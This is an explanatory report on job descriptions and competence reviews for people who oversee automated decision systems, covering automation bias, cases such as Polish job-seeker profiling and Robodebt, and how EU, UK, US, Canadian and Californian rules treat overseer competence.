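# Job descriptions and periodic competence reviews for people who oversee automated decision systems

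## What overseers do and why their competence is in question

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. Public authorities use such systems to work out who qualifies for a social benefit, banks to approve credit, employers to sort job applicants and hospitals to flag suspicious scans. The organisation that uses the system is its deployer. Where a wrong output could seriously harm someone, the deployer often assigns an overseer, a person who checks the outputs and has the power to change, reject or stop them. An override is a decision by the overseer that departs from the system's output.

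Laws and policies increasingly require overseers to be competent, but few specify what an overseer has to know or how to check that they know it. Two ordinary tools of personnel management could provide this. A job description sets out the post's tasks and powers and the abilities it requires. A competence review periodically assesses whether the person in the post can still do the job described.

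### Systems that decide and systems that recommend

Automated decision systems can be simple programs that follow fixed rules, without any artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts these as well as programs that learn from data, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws examples from both. Simple programs can do a great deal of damage. Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with the tax office's records. Mismatches often led to a debt notice that no one had properly reviewed.

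An automated system may stop a benefit payment by itself, or it may recommend stopping the payment and leave the decision to an officer. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they frequently followed the tool.

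Whether a system decides or only recommends therefore depends on how people use it as well as on how it was built. If an officer accepts a recommendation because a computer produced it, the person concerned gets the same result as if the system had decided alone. The EDPS advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to oversee the system as if it ran autonomously. A deployer cannot safely require less of an overseer just because the software only makes recommendations.

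### Reviewing cases and supervising the system

Some overseers review single cases. A caseworker, for example, reads a file and the proposed decision, then accepts or overrides it. Others supervise the system as a whole. They watch its outputs over days or weeks and hold stop authority, the power to halt the whole system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in medicine between real-time and systemic oversight. Its example of the first is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, and its example of the second is a system designer who follows the model's performance over many tasks and eventually retrains it.

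One way to tell the roles apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person a "gate" if no decision can leave the process until that person contributes, and a "switch" if decisions go out by default and the person can only step in. An officer who has to sign every refusal of benefit is a gate. An officer who has one hour to veto a refusal before it goes out is a switch, though both may use the same screen. Most case reviewers are gates and most system supervisors are switches, but the officer with the veto is a switch who reviews single cases.

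The roles also require different abilities. A case reviewer in a benefits agency has to know the benefit rules and be able to read a payslip to spot an error in a file. A supervisor has to notice patterns across files, such as a sudden rise in refusals in one district, and judge whether they justify stopping the system.

Baum and Laux define "human oversight" more narrowly than most legal writing does. They reserve the term for a person who is systematically prepared, consciously monitors the system and can intervene to reduce risk substantially. On their account, someone who must click "approve" on every case but does so without judgment is part of the system rather than its overseer. This strict definition would exclude many people whom deployers now call overseers, but it shows why a person's presence in the process is little evidence of their competence.

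Often one person has to fill both roles because nobody else is available. Baum and Laux warn that this person then has less critical distance, because he or she is judging a process while taking part in it. They suggest placing an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to show where the frontline person's judgment differs from independent benchmarks.

### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

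Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. A benefits officer who signs a computer-generated demand for repayment without opening the claimant's payslips shows this bias, even if the demand turns out to be right.

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, as the officer did by signing the demand when the payslips would have shown that the claimant owed nothing. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output. For example, after a bad week with the software, the officer might cancel a demand for money that the claimant did owe.

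Automation bias is a disposition, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance are outcomes that a deployer can count if someone knows the right answer in each case. A deployer that wants to measure its overseers' competence has to count both, because an officer who overrides every decision would never over-rely on the system but would still be useless.

Experiments have found automation bias even among experienced professionals, but carelessness is only one reason overseers accept bad outputs. The EDPS describes some who don't challenge an output because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right, and others who feel unqualified to question a calculation based on specialised data. Training might help those who feel unqualified, but it would do much less for those who fear the consequences.

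### The profiling of job seekers in Poland

The Polish public employment service is the best-documented example of overseers who had the power to override a system but rarely used it. In 2014 the service introduced a program that sorted every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles, based on the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from data already on file, such as age, sex and education, and an adviser entered the other sixteen during an interview. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. People in the second profile had the widest choice. Those in the third, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to the regular services, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed. They had no right to appeal their profile.

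The adviser was the safeguard, since the software allowed advisers to change the profile it calculated. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reported from ministry data that advisers had done so in 0.58 percent of profilings. Yet 49.3 percent of advisers had used the option at least once, so they knew how to override the program and had at some point seen reason to, but they left almost all other profiles unchanged.

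Other figures are in the same range. Jedrzej Niklas's AlgorithmWatch article, *Poland*, gives just under 1 case in 100, based on early statistics. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) is the source of a later estimate of below 4 percent.

A low override rate does not prove bad oversight, because advisers would have had little to correct if the program had been nearly always right. But there is good reason to doubt that it was. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards: the data on the unemployed were unreliable, the designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and they had fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis.

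Nobody can calculate the advisers' detection rate, the share of wrong profiles that they overrode, without knowing how many profiles were wrong. An override rate of 0.58 percent means 58 overrides in 10,000 profilings. If, for example, one profile in twenty was wrong, there would be 500 wrong profiles, and the advisers would have caught fewer than 12 percent of them even if every override corrected a real error.

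Workload explains part of this. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite December 2014 ministry statistics showing that the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews took four minutes at most. The software also made it easier to accept a profile than to change it. Advisers who accepted the profile had nothing further to do, but those who changed it had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect, and the software warned them that the system registered all such changes.

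The EDPS adds that advisers had too little training and no clear guidelines on when and how to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The evidence for these points is weaker than for the workload figures. The EDPS cites an AlgorithmWatch article on the case, which confirms that advisers lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors but does not mention training. The ministry's training material did offer some guidance. It allowed advisers to change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers, which may help them catch a dishonest claimant but gives them little help in recognising when the program itself is wrong.

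Ignorance and misplaced trust cannot fully explain why staff were reluctant to overrule the tool, because they had a low opinion of it. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) also found advisers who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and they attribute the reluctance to policy and the organisation of the work. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on the advisers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and argues that earlier research concentrated on cognitive limitations and neglected such context.

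The override figures also leave out some of what the advisers did. The question about obstacles to finding work had no answer option for homelessness. One adviser said she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Choices like these could change a person's score but were not recorded as overrides. An auditor who looked only at the override log would have misjudged how much the advisers deferred to the program and how much discretion they used.

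Poland ended the system for other reasons. Its Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have defined the data the tool used. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

The Polish case suggests a limit to what competence reviews can achieve. Better training and clear criteria for overriding might have raised the override rate somewhat, and a review might have exposed the lack of both. But advisers with five minutes per person would still have lacked time to think, and these measures would not have protected them from managers who did not want overrides. Management was also an obstacle in Australia's Robodebt scheme. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding to override the debt notices, but management's targets rewarded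 the number of notices over their accuracy.

### Levitina's proposal

In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (December 2024), the technology lawyer Anna Levitina suggests that the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment could require detailed job descriptions and periodic assessments for overseers. Deployers would then have to document overseers' competence and keep checking it. An impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks that a system poses to people and of the measures against those risks. EU law already requires such assessments for some systems, under the AI Act and the data protection regulation (GDPR).

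The assessments would test whether overseers understand the technical and operational side of the system, and whether they can judge critically what happens when a human and an algorithm decide together. An overseer might know exactly how a scoring program weighs income and still not notice that they now accept its scores out of habit.

Levitina observes that putting a human in the process does not automatically protect anyone. The person may be poorly qualified, may trust the software too little or too much, and may bring their own biases. The law requires overseers to be competent, but it does not explicitly oblige deployers to show that the people they have assigned are competent, so the requirement risks "existing only on paper". The people affected cannot make up for this, because they must rely on the human review the deployer provides and have no influence over its quality.

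Levitina also objects that the rules concentrate on the risks of the AI system and pay little attention to those from the overseer and from the interaction between the two. She sees the human and the software as one decision process and argues that overseers should meet standards as rigorous as those for the systems they oversee. She therefore proposes a longer list of measures: records of what overseers contributed, so that others can audit it; overseers who can explain why they overrode a decision; second opinions; channels for reporting problems; and protection against retaliation. The last two would have mattered in Poland, where advisers feared their supervisors.

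She wants overseers to show integrity, prudence, impartiality and benevolence as well as knowledge, and some of these are harder to test than others. A deployer can check whether someone spots a miscalculated income, but it is much less clear how the deployer would assess benevolence every year or what it would do about a low score.

Levitina concedes that the scheme may run into organisational and economic constraints and a shortage of staff. An agency with 234 clients for each adviser would have to find time for the reviews. Feedback from overseers depends on their willingness to speak openly, which organisational culture and power relations can suppress. Without a legal mandate for specific measures, deployers may do the minimum that compliance requires. Levitina's case is also legal and conceptual, and she offers no trial showing that periodic assessment helps overseers catch more errors.

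Green (2021) is more sceptical about relying on individual overseers. He argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms are flawed, and he proposes making institutions the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and present empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could adopt the system. Green wants evidence about the oversight arrangement before it starts, while Levitina wants continuing checks on the people in it. The two proposals are compatible because a well-designed competence review would produce some of the evidence Green asks for, though a badly designed one would only appear to do so.

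Levitina does not say who should assess overseers' competence, on what cases, how many errors an overseer may miss, how often to repeat the assessment or what should happen when an overseer fails. Official guidance has moved a little since then. In 2025 the EDPS called for standard measures of how well human oversight performs. It has also published a practical checklist on human intervention for EU bodies, which DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* recommends both to them and to companies. Gaube and colleagues, writing in 2026, list the more basic question of who is qualified to oversee an AI system among those that still need an answer.

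## Which rules require competent overseers and what they leave open

In 2024, Levitina objected that EU law requires competent overseers but does not oblige deployers to show that they have any. Legislators and regulators in Europe and elsewhere have since rewritten several of the relevant rules, but the objection still applies to most of them.

Some rules require a deployer to assign overseers with certain qualities, including competence, so a deployer with incompetent overseers is in breach. Other rules only restrict decisions that software makes alone. A deployer can avoid these restrictions by having a capable person take a real part in each decision, but it can often do without overseers if it meets the conditions for automated decisions.

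The rules also differ in whether they require training (the person has received instruction), competence (the person can do the work) or authority (the person may override an output). A few also require recurring assessment of the overseer or protect the overseer from punishment for overriding. The Polish advisers had authority without this protection, so it helps to check each rule for each element separately.

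### Articles 14, 26 and 27 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI that helps to grant or withdraw public benefits, assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or support certain police work. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the deployer and the provider, which develops the system.

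Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. The design must let an overseer understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. This list is the closest the Act comes to a syllabus for overseers. But Article 14 concerns what the system makes possible, so a provider can comply even if nobody at the deployer has learned to do these things.

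Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act doesn't define any of these words. It sets no test of competence and no interval for repeating one, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Other parts of Article 26 affect the overseer's job indirectly. The deployer must suspend a system when it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Somebody in the organisation therefore needs the authority to stop the system, though the Act does not require that person to be the overseer. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An agency that deletes logs after six months but reviews its overseers once a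 year would have logs for only half of the period under review.

The Act is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will carry out human oversight, but does not have to state who the overseers are or what they can do. Levitina wants to add job descriptions and periodic competence assessments for overseers to these requirements.

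None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses named above and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems that reach the market before the relevant date are exempt until someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that has run the same software since 2025 may therefore have until August 2030 to assign competent overseers under the AI Act.

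### AI literacy and "necessary competence"

Article 4 of the AI Act, which already applies, covers AI literacy, and deployers may confuse it with the duty to have competent overseers. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The original version of Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

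The Digital Omnibus weakened this requirement. The amended text, which Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes in full in *AI literacy*, requires only "measures to support the development of AI literacy". Organisations need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", but they must take account of people's existing knowledge and the context in which they use the system. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, organisations also need no standardised training, outside certificate or AI officer. The regulator recommends keeping records, however, and warns that a lack of literacy can breach an organisation's duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm.

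Article 26(2) covers only the people who oversee high-risk systems, but it requires each of them to have the necessary competence. Article 4 covers everyone who works with AI on the organisation's behalf, and the organisation can satisfy it by taking suitable measures. If a benefits agency sends all its caseworkers on a two-hour AI course, the attendance list may be good evidence under Article 4. It is poor evidence under Article 26(2), because it does not show that any caseworker can recognise a miscalculated income.

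The two duties overlap. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, treats adequate AI literacy as part of the competence an overseer needs. The sentence in Article 4 that rules out a guaranteed level applies only to "this obligation", so it should not lower the standard for overseers. That is the more natural reading, but no court has had the chance to confirm it because the duty in Article 26(2) is not yet in force.

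### The GDPR's test of authority and competence

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers simple programs as well as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

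Article 22 does not describe the person whose involvement would take a decision outside its scope. The EU's data protection authorities described that person in guidelines adopted in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's authority (the AEPD), quotes them: the person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated.

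The AEPD turns this into four criteria. It uses "competence" to mean legal power, as when a court is competent to hear a case. A prison officer who may not change a prediction of reoffending lacks competence in this sense, even if he understands the prediction well. The AEPD places the ability to judge the decision under preparation and training. For example, a person must be a health professional in the relevant specialty to dispute an automated diagnosis, and some posts need further training in how particular decisions work in practice.

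On independence, the AEPD asks whether anything discourages the person from disputing the output, such as a limit on the number of disputes, harm to those who raise them or the organisation's investment in the system. It also calls for continuous review of the decision process, including assurances that the person is diligent. This comes close to a recurring assessment, but it covers how people behave in the process and does not retest their skills.

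The last criterion, means, covers information, tools, time and a procedure that lets the person step in before the decision takes effect. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day. That is 10,000 pages, or about 21 a minute over eight hours, and no training would enable a person to review them at that rate.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority consulted on similar guidance in March 2025 and published the final version that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance has a four-part framework and requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm does not use. The authority's draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), explains why with an example. A civil servant with a background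 in social work might once have judged a family's finances by talking to them at home, but now both sides depend on an online form. Some situations are too complex for a form, so the assessor needs the freedom to depart from it.

Guidance of this kind does not bind courts, but breaking Article 22 itself can lead to large fines. In 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for making fully automated decisions about drivers and failing to inform them, as the consultant Hennis reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026). Software had blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber is appealing and maintains that people now take part in these decisions. The fine does not settle how skilled a reviewer has to be, because the decisions it punished had no human reviewer.

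A skilled reviewer may also come too late in the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank or other third party relies on it decisively. A bank cannot change that by assigning a knowledgeable loan officer who nearly always follows the score.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

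The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new articles that took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people concerned and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would affect an agency that pays disability benefits.

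These rules apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not require the human to be competent or trained, and it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has proposed a fuller test in its March draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A human should review the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence that outcome, have discretion and authority to alter the decision, and take the relevant data into account. The person should also be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Every decision about a person needs this involvement, so spot checks are not enough. A system supervisor who samples one file in twenty would not provide meaningful human involvement, however competent,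 because the other nineteen decisions go out unchecked.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment, explains why the regulator looks beyond training. Most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every score. She read the applications that the tool marked green but rejected the red ones after a glance. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. A written test would not have revealed the problem, because the manager knew what she was supposed to do.

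The guidance is not final. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) notes that regulations now also require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice.

British police work under parallel rules in the Data Protection Act 2018, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). A police force may withhold the usual safeguards, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. The person who reconsiders it is then the main protection against an error, but the law doesn't require that person to have any particular skill. The standard is lower still for the intelligence services. Their rules on entirely automated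 processing don't apply to a decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it, even if nobody uses that opportunity.

### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator also uses human involvement to determine which systems its rules cover. Its regulations on automated decisionmaking technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and they apply to businesses but not public agencies.

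The regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if the human decision-maker knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. The requirement to know how to interpret the output is a small competence test in the binding text, and neither the GDPR nor the UK Act has an equivalent in its own binding text. The regulations do not require training or any later check that the person still has this knowledge.

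### Protection for overseers in platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery services that organise work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee automated decisions and override them.

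It also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. The AI Act has no equivalent protection for ordinary overrides. It extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but an officer who overrides a wrong benefit calculation is doing routine work and usually has no breach to report.

The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers. This evaluation does not cover the overseers, although a platform could use it to find out whether they had caught the harmful decisions.

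Online platforms have a lighter duty under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. When a user complains about the removal of a post or the suspension of an account, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. The Act does not specify what qualifications these staff need. The largest platforms must publish information on their moderators' qualifications, language skills and training, which outsiders can examine, but this requirement sets no minimum standard.

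### Federal agencies in the United States and Canada

Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), is the only binding rule compared here that expressly requires an assessment of the people who use the system. The director of the White House budget office sent it to US federal agencies in April 2025. It requires "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for operators of high-impact AI, so that they can interpret and act on the output and manage the risks. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it decides who may receive or keep critical federal benefits.

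M-25-21 requires training to be specific to the system and how the agency uses it. The agency chooses how often to train, and the memorandum does not specify what an assessment should contain, who should conduct it or what score is sufficient. An agency could argue that a short quiz after each course complies. The memorandum that M-25-21 replaced expressly mentioned automation bias as a problem for operators to combat, but M-25-21 does not.

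Vought gave agencies a year to document that they follow these practices, and an agency that does not comply must stop using the AI. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it. Limited pilot programmes are exempt.

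Canada bases training requirements on the harm that a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels, from those whose decisions have brief, reversible effects to those whose decisions often have irreversible effects. In the 2023 text, level I requires no training, and level II requires only documentation on how the system works. Level III adds mandatory courses for employees. At level IV, the courses must recur, and the department must have a way to verify that employees have completed them. A person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

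Even the strictest level verifies only that employees attended training, and an employee can complete every course on time and still miss most of the system's errors. The directive does reach further than many rules in that it also covers systems that merely support a decision, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains, so a department cannot avoid it by having an officer sign at the end.

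The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability of senior officials, and better testing and monitoring, and does not mention training. The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, had proposed training for each employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system. It also proposed requiring departments to record human overrides and use them to find problems. A department should take its exact duties from the amended directive, since neither the 2023 text nor the draft settles them.

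### The status of the EDPS report and checklist

The most detailed official advice on overseers is voluntary. The EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight analyses common misconceptions and suggests remedies. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, builds on that report and is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The EDPS states that the checklist is not designed as a formal compliance tool and does not determine where the law requires human oversight. Completing it therefore does not prove compliance with the AI Act or data protection law, and a national benefits agency, which the EDPS does not supervise, can choose whether to use it.

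The checklist nevertheless covers more than any of the binding rules, including a competency matrix, periodic tests of operators and a way to stop the system without fear of reprisal. Under the checklist, institutions should also not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

### Gaps that deployers have to fill

The AI Act will require a European benefits agency to give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support, and data protection guidance adds that they must really consider each case. No binding rule will settle the practical questions that Levitina left open, such as how many errors an overseer may miss. Recurring assessment is compulsory only for American federal agencies, and only rules on platform work specifically protect people who override automated decisions.

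Coverage also depends on the type of software. M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow human-written rules, and the AI Act's definition of AI excludes most of them. A simple matching program like Robodebt could fall outside both. The GDPR and the Canadian directive can apply to such programs, but neither requires anyone to reassess the overseers' competence.

| Rule | Competence | Training | Authority to override | Recurring assessment of overseers | Protection of overseers |
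|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2), from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, undefined | Yes, undefined | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 4 | No guaranteed level | Measures to support AI literacy | No | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In EU guidelines | In Spanish criteria | In EU guidelines | No; Spanish criteria call for review of the process | No; Spanish criteria examine pressure on the person |
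| UK data protection law | In draft guidance | In draft guidance | In draft guidance | No | No |
| California's regulations | Must know how to interpret the output | No | Yes | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, undefined | Yes, undefined | Yes | No; platforms evaluate the decisions every two years | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | "Appropriately qualified" | No; largest platforms report on it | Not specified | No | No |
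| US memorandum M-25-21 | Only as the aim of training and assessment | Yes, periodic | Not specified | Yes, content left to the agency | No |
| Canadian directive, 2023 text | Only as the aim of training | Rises with impact level | Human makes final decision at levels III and IV | No; proof of course completion at level IV | No |
| EDPS checklist, voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

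## Analysing the work before writing the job description

The law leaves "competence" mostly undefined, so a deployer has to work out from the job itself what its overseers need. A task analysis is a study of what a piece of work demands: what the worker has to notice and decide, with what information and in how much time. For an overseer it has four steps:

1. List the errors the system is likely to make and whom each one harms.
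2. Work out what evidence would reveal each error.
3. Check that the overseer can see that evidence before the decision does harm.
4. Estimate the number of cases and the minutes each one takes.

From here on, this report uses an invented benefits agency as its example. The agency's system compares the income claimants reported with their tax records and produces 400 repayment demands a day, of which 20 (5 percent) are wrong. The agency wants overseers to check every demand before it goes out.

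### Errors, evidence and timing

The agency can draw its list of errors from complaints, successful appeals and tests on closed cases whose right answer it knows. Part of its list might look like this:

| Error | Who suffers | Evidence that reveals it | Can the overseer see it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system spreads a year's income evenly over twelve months | People with seasonal or irregular work | Monthly payslips | Only if the agency asks the claimant for them first |
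| The system uses another person's tax record | Claimants with common names | Tax number and address in both records | Yes, both are on the screen |
| The system misses income that a claimant reported by letter | People who report changes on paper | The scanned letter | Only with access to a separate archive |
| The system misses an overpayment | Taxpayers, and claimants whose debt keeps growing | The employer's income report | No, because the system issues no demand |

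Overseers who check only the demands will never see the error in the last row. Someone has to sample the cases in which the system did nothing, and the agency must decide whether that is part of the overseers' job.

The supplier's documentation can help with the list, but it may be incomplete. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn that when recruitment software is built on another company's language model, missing technical information from that company can leave the deployer struggling to oversee the software. The deployer then has to rely more on its own tests and should expect gaps in its list.

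A British case shows why the evidence deserves as much attention as the errors. In 2024 the tax authority, HMRC, tested matching Child Benefit claims with travel records to find parents who had left the country. It first checked its payroll tax records for signs that a claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12 percent of the matches, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). When HMRC expanded the scheme in 2025, it skipped this check in around 23,500 enquiries. The government's written answer to the UK Parliament (2025) gives streamlining as the reason, while the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* reports the auditors' finding that HMRC lacked experienced staff.

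Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that by the end of December HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants under enquiry. Those it had wrongly cut off included residents of Northern Ireland who had flown home through airports in the Republic of Ireland.

The payroll check would probably not have protected all of them. If it had again removed 12 percent of matches, it would have spared about 2,900 people. Payroll records also cannot clear a parent who has no job. An analyst who asks whom each error harms would notice this gap and look for further evidence, such as a child's school attendance.

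The time an overseer has to find evidence depends partly on the decision. A repayment demand can usually wait a week while the claimant sends payslips, but suspending a payment hurts a family at once, so the overseer needs the evidence before the suspension.

### Volume and minutes per case

Dividing staff hours by the number of cases gives the time available for each case, which may be much less than a proper check needs. To find the time needed, the agency should time experienced staff as they check a sample of files with no other cases waiting.

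The Superior Court of Los Angeles illustrates the difference. Companies that buy unpaid debts ask it for default judgments, which they can win when the debtor does not respond. The requests don't come from an automated system, but court staff do much the same work as the agency's overseers, because they compare a claim for money with a file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys have about four minutes to verify more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. Law students trained by a lawyer took 14.1 minutes. Experienced attorneys may need less time, but four minutes appears to be too little. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 percent should have led to a smaller sum, and 32 percent contained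 errors that the company should have corrected first.

The invented agency finds that a proper check takes 12 minutes, so checking 400 demands a day takes 80 hours of work. An overseer has about 6 productive hours a day, so the agency needs 14 overseers (80 ÷ 6 = 13.3, rounded up). If one of them is ill, the others can check only 390 of the 400 demands.

But the agency has only 4 overseers. Together they have 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, which gives each case 3.6 minutes.

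*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the same constraint as a formula. If V is the number of outputs to review, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' total time, proper review is possible only if V × L ≤ C. For the agency, V × L is 80 hours and C is 24 hours, so the overseers have 30 percent of the time they need. Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The agency's shortfall is simple arithmetic, but the number of errors overseers miss when they have to hurry is harder to know.

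If the four overseers spent 12 minutes on each of 120 demands picked at random, they would on average open 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Spending 3.6 minutes on every demand would let them see all 20, but the agency cannot work out from the staffing figures how many they would recognise. Evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed American examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. The examiners then scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

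### Four conditions for effective oversight

Overseers also need things that no staffing calculation covers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and identifies four conditions a person needs in order to reduce it.

- **Power to intervene ("causal power").** The overseer can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work, or a veto that everyone else disregards, does not count.
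- **Access to information ("epistemic access").** The overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. This knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Control over one's own actions ("self-control").** The overseer can choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
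- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager whose task is to invite only the strongest candidates may not want to correct unfairness by inviting people whom the software ranked lower.

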